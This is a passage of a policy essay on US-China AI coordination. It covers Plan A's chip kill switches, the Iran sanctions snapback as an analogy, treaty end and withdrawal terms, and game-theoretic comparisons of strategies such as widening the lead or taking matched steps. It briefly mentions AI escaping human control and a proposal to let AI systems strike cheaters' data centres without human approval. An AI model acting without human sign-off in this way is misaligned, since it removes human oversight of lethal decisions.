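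Suppose a state counts being dominated as a loss of 100 and losing its AI economy as a loss of 40. If destruction would remove the danger completely, the state will order it only when the rival's breach creates more than a 40 percent chance of domination. If the rival has already copied its new model to a safe place, so that destruction removes only half the danger, the chance has to exceed 80 percent. If the economy also depends so heavily on AI that losing it counts as a loss of 60, the state will not order the destruction at all.

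Kokotajlo wants destruction to be very expensive so that no government threatens it over a tariff. He told 80,000 Hours that a future American government might call everyone's bluff and build superintelligence because it believed its safety methods worked. He argued that other countries would hold back only if they thought the danger was moderate, and that the world would still have gained several years to prepare. In the example, however, a state would tolerate a danger of up to 40 percent.

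Speed is another difficulty. Kokotajlo wants data centres to publish their research logs continuously, because a company audited only monthly could start a dangerous project as soon as the auditors left. But with so much compute, an intelligence explosion might finish within days. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres, and possibly letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a cheater's sites without human approval. That would make punishment more certain, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy.

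Other proposals would leave less to destroy in a crisis. Forethought's plan, for example, would freeze construction first and advance through software. Governments could easily switch to building more compute later, whereas under Plan A they would have to destroy valuable data centres to switch the other way. Kokotajlo calls Forethought's plan a reasonable alternative, although software progress is harder to undo.

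A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed going further by dismantling the chip industry when the deal began, so that rebuilding it and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. This would also be a strong signal, because a state planning a breakout would be giving up the means. The planners replied that the idea might be as good as Plan A, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more dangerous if nobody else had many.

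### Who decides that a breach has occurred?

The main objection in *Is it Actually a Deal?* is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider this safe, but American ones want to ban it. The two presidents threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

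Radar can show that a country has launched missiles, but there is no equally clear sign that AI research has become dangerous. Experts would have to judge, and they often disagree. The post's author therefore doubts that either country would put its economy at its rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes.

Kokotajlo replied that the planners had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He also argued that transparency and the power to destroy each other's compute would improve on the present situation even without formal rules. The critic answered that the lack of rules would make governments less willing to sign. Kokotajlo's reply does not address this point, because a deal can be better than no deal and still be too risky for a distrustful government to accept.

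### The Iranian snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a formal procedure for reversing a concession. The United Nations lifted its sanctions, but any participant could trigger their return, or "snapback", by notifying the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) describes the procedure as a reverse veto.

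Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. Russia and China then tried to postpone the deadline and failed. The three European governments declared the sanctions back in force on 28 September.

Plan A's chip codes would work similarly, because reversal would happen unless somebody acted to prevent it. But the snapback depended on other countries accepting that the notice was valid. Iran's foreign minister recalled in Iran International (2025) that 13 members of the Council rejected a US attempt to trigger it in 2020, after the United States had left the deal. Iran rejected the European notice too. A chip that needs a code would stop working without it whether or not anyone accepted the reason, so a kill switch would be harder to resist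 but also harder to correct after a mistake.

The snapback let the European governments take back their concession, but it did not restore the situation of 2015. Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 had damaged Iran's enrichment plants. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* reported that Iran still had the materials to resume enrichment and that outsiders were unsure where its nuclear material was. The association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported that Iran moved to suspend its agreement with international inspectors after the sanctions returned. Similarly, a state that shut down its rival's chips would probably lose access to the rival's data centres just when it most needed to know what was happening there.

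### When the limits should end

An agreement also needs a way to end if it succeeds. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that stated conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly covered what would happen if a state wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

Finke considers a limit on training compute like the one that Scher and colleagues drafted, and assumes that no state can switch off another's chips. Governments would raise the limit in steps once certain conditions were met. A fixed date would be easy to verify, but it could arrive before AI had become safe, and companies could prepare to race as soon as it did. A panel of safety experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict. If the condition were a period without AI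 accidents, somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause one.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the limits for two years or end them.

A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre, which has taken about four months in the fastest case so far. A longer notice period could leave members bound by the limit while the outsider caught up. But a government more worried about another member would want longer notice so that it had more time to respond. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years'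 notice, the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons required six months, and New START required three months. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

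## What competing AI strategies risk if they misjudge the rival

Plan A and the treaty drafts describe what two governments could do once they agreed to hold back. The United States and China have made no such agreement, and Americans disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some want the United States to widen its lead before it negotiates. Some would regulate American companies first and invite China to follow, while others would hold back only under a verified deal. Many employees of AI companies want to build the means of slowing down now and decide later whether to use them. Any of these strategies could go badly if its supporters have misjudged what China wants.

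### Widening the lead first

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories trail by at least several months and stay that close by smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models. Anthropic wants the US government to stop all three, and cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

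Anthropic fears that the Chinese government would use the best models to automate repression and strengthen its army. It also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It supports safety talks with China but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead.

In June, the company's chief executive, Amodei, added a diplomatic plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Democracies would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. The plan therefore combines pressure with a promise, as successful coercion requires. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and China's leaders may think they need it to stay in power, in which case the promise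 is worth little to them.

Neither document proposed slowing American development. The May paper sought to slow Chinese development and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies. In June Amodei called for mandatory tests of the most powerful models and for the government to have the power to block their release. He thought tougher rules might become necessary, perhaps soon, but did not want them adopted before the evidence supported them.

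By September he had gone further. In a new essay, he urged AI companies to slow down and wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). He still wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

If China is greedy, a wide lead protects the United States well. A rival two years behind would struggle to gain a decisive advantage, and American companies would have time to make their systems safer. They might not use that time, because they could still be racing each other. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, several laboratories, all American, still compete at the frontier, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a race among companies that a lead over China would not end.

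If China wants only security, the same policy gives it good reason to be afraid. In his June essay, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Anthropic wants a lead of one to two years. In its paper, it denies that the contest has a finish line and expresses hope for peaceful relations, but Chinese planners will probably give more weight to the chips they cannot buy. They might respond with more espionage or prepare to sabotage American projects.

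Anthropic answers a related objection, that export controls will only speed up China's own chip industry. It cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This is evidence that a frightened China could not catch up quickly in chips, but it gives no reason to think China would be less frightened.

### Would a larger lead make an American offer more credible?

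Supporters of a wide American lead in AI expect it to persuade China to negotiate. A larger lead makes racing less attractive to China, but it also makes American promises harder to believe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China values a freeze at 4 if the United States keeps its word and at −10 if the United States breaks it and dominates. When the American lead is small, China values continuing the race at 1, so it must be at least 79 percent sure that the United States will keep its word before it accepts the freeze. When the lead is large, China values the race at −4 and needs to be only 43 percent sure. But suppose the larger lead, and the way the United States obtained it, also lower China's confidence in American promises from 80 percent to 40. China would then refuse a freeze that it would have accepted when the lead was small.

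A leading state that stops gives up a good chance of winning, but it gives up nothing by offering to negotiate later while it keeps pulling ahead. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, and the paper does not specify how large it should get before the United States stops widening it. The leader also needs a deal less as its lead grows.

### Regulating at home first

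Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on Plan A, suggests that the United States could regulate its own companies first and invite China to do the same. He reasons that Chinese progress draws on American progress, so slowing frontier AI development in the United States would slow China too.

Anthropic's evidence about distillation supports Kokotajlo's premise, although Anthropic draws a different conclusion from it. A government could both stop China from copying American models, as Anthropic proposes, and give China less to copy, as Kokotajlo proposes.

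The United States could also start soon. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules without new verification technology, but warns that rules binding only American companies may put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, went further in September, saying that a moratorium would make the United States lose its advantage over China.

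How much of its lead the United States would lose to a greedy China depends on how much China copies. Suppose the American lead is eight months and the United States stops for six. If China moves at half its usual speed because it has less to copy, it gains three months and the lead falls to five. If China does not slow down at all, the lead falls to two. The United States could limit the damage by deciding beforehand how much of its lead it was willing to give up. Domestic rules can also backfire if they slow the leader most when its systems are most capable, as they do in Gan's model.

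If China is a security seeker, the United States could reassure it by showing restraint first in a way that an offer cannot. China would see the United States give something up without demanding anything in return, and Chinese leaders could follow without seeming to yield to pressure. They might still explain the restraint away, since an American slowdown after a series of accidents would look like a response to America's own problems.

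### Holding back only under a verified deal

Many people who want a slowdown think no country should attempt one alone, because the first to stop would give its rival the lead. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach. On 4 June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September that such a deal would need only "a one-page document" and that Trump and Xi should share a Nobel peace prize if they reached one, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). One page could state what both countries want to avoid, but it could hardly contain the rules on inspections, chip registers and permitted research that would let either country rely on the other's word.

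Negotiating a deal with inspections is fairly safe against a greedy rival. The United States keeps developing AI until the deal takes effect, so China gains little by stalling. After that, how much the United States could lose depends on how quickly inspectors can detect a breakout.

The danger is greater if China is a security seeker. Both governments might truthfully say they would stop if the other did, yet keep racing because nobody had built the means to verify it. Their statements would not reassure each other, because a greedy state could say the same thing. If a government insists on verification but does not fund its development, it is in practice choosing to race.

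### Building the option and deciding later

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter that addressed this gap. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stresses that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. The letter later passed 1,300 signatures.

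IFP examined the letter's reasoning and found some evidence that companies are close to automating AI research, but only qualitative arguments that this would be dangerous and that pacing would help. It still thought the risk serious enough to justify preparing. Under its version of pacing, governments would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encourage any company that crossed one to move staff and compute into safety work or useful applications.

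IFP's 23 recommendations include a consortium to develop verification technology, a data centre that outsiders can fully verify, and joint work with China on guidelines for rapid AI progress. IFP chose measures that would be worth having even if the danger never materialised, and that should not put the more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

If China is greedy, the United States would lose little by preparing, because nobody would have slowed down. If China is a security seeker, some of the preparations could work against each other. IFP also recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, and more spying on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and chip companies. The spying could help the United States either verify a deal or win a race, and China would have trouble telling which purpose it served. IFP adds that even "paced" AI research might advance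 much faster than AI does today, which Chinese officials might not recognise as restraint.

Delay is dangerous whatever China wants. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does more than 99 percent of research tasks by 2032. Plan A's supporters think the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. If work began at the start of 2027, it would finish in 2028 or 2029. That may be too late if the company leaders are right, but it would leave several years if METR's forecast is correct.

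### How the choice looks from Beijing

If both countries stopped improving their models tomorrow, the United States would still have the better ones. It would also keep adding compute faster if its chip controls stayed in force. China would in effect have promised not to catch up. A trailing state may therefore see a freeze as making its inferiority permanent, even if it fears uncontrolled AI as much as the leader does.

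Amodei's September essay proposed a slowdown with continued chip controls, and the reaction in China was hostile. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance.

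State media have an interest in weakening the controls, so these reactions are poor evidence of what China's leaders privately fear. But the experts were right that many Americans on both sides want to stay ahead. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. The day after his essay appeared, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down calls for a slowdown.

Other Chinese statements have been more encouraging. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a centre at Fudan University (2026) wrote that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). None of these statements includes an offer to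 slow Chinese AI development. They could come from a frightened country that wants help with a common danger, or from an ambitious one that wants fewer restrictions on its supply of chips.

China could misjudge the United States too. If it accepted a freeze from a greedy America, it might end up permanently subordinate. If it refused one from an America that wanted only safety, it would prolong a race that it is likely to lose and that might end in disaster for both. Terms that let China narrow the gap in compute, as Plan A's do, would make a freeze easier for it to accept, but would also leave the United States less time to respond if China cheated.

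### Will distrust defeat any deal?

Before the September summit between Trump and Xi, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that the two leaders would agree on little. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts thought a slowdown was unlikely.

The best evidence for their view was that the two governments struggled even to meet. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May to restart official AI talks, the first since 2024. American officials wanted at least one round devoted to AI before Xi's visit in September, and a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI became one item in a meeting about trade.

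The danger of an AI race gives the United States and China a reason to want a deal, but it does not show how two suspicious governments could reach one. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the race could drive all of humanity "off a cliff". The case for verification is a better answer to the problem of distrust, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles while they remained enemies.

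Events since then have partly supported both sides. The September summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel but no binding agreement. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments".

In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. They also discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That commitment is much broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and even harder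 to verify. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China, and at the same gathering Trump opposed global rules for AI.

Distrust has therefore not prevented every agreement, but a greedy state could have signed the November measures as readily as the earlier ones.

### The strategies compared

The table sets each American strategy against what China might want. The last row describes a way to reduce the harm from guessing wrong about what China wants.

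| Strategy | If China is a security seeker | If China is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the lead, then negotiate | Fear may drive it to race harder or sabotage American projects | Good protection, if American companies use the time for safety |
| Regulate at home, then invite China to match | Strong reassurance, if China believes the motive | The lead shrinks until the United States changes course |
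| Hold back only under a verified deal | Works if the deal comes in time, and otherwise both race | Losses depend on how fast inspectors detect a breakout |
| Build the option, decide later | Keeps a deal possible, though chip controls and spying may alarm it | Little loss before the decision |
| Take small matched steps | Trust can grow, perhaps too slowly | The loss is limited to about one step |

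### Why small steps are safer but slow

Two rivals can divide a large concession into small steps, with each waiting for the other to match one step before taking the next. Suppose a full halt is worth 4 more to a state than racing if its rival also halts, and 12 less if the rival keeps racing. To halt all at once, the state would have to be at least 75 percent sure that its rival will halt too. If it instead halts in 12 equal steps and stops when the rival fails to match one, it can lose at most 1. It should then be willing to begin if it is only 20 percent sure that the rival will complete the sequence.

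The calculation assumes that the state notices an unmatched step before it takes the next one, and that no single step gives the rival a decisive advantage. The second assumption may fail for AI, where the last step before superintelligence could matter more than all the others. A greedy rival could match the early steps while giving up little, then cheat on the last one.

Small steps also take time. If each takes three months to negotiate, carry out and check, a sequence of 12 takes three years. If the sequence began in January 2027, only eight steps would be complete by the end of 2028, when some company leaders expect AI research to be fully automated. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, but no measure reported from those meetings limited training or compute. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) observes that most institutions, including governments,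 cannot keep up with AI.

Faster progress also makes each step larger. METR found that pretraining loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. At that rate, a rival that cheats for three months gains as much, on this measure, as it once would have in 21 months. To keep a cheater's possible gain as small as it was at the old rate, the two sides would have to check each other about every 13 days instead of every three months.

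Governments could save time by agreeing on the whole sequence at the start, so that each verified step led to the next without another summit. IFP's conditional thresholds could serve as a model. Governments could also take fewer, larger steps. Using only four would shorten the process from three years to one, but a rival that cheated could then inflict a loss of 3 instead of 1, and a state would need to be 43 percent sure of its rival before it began.
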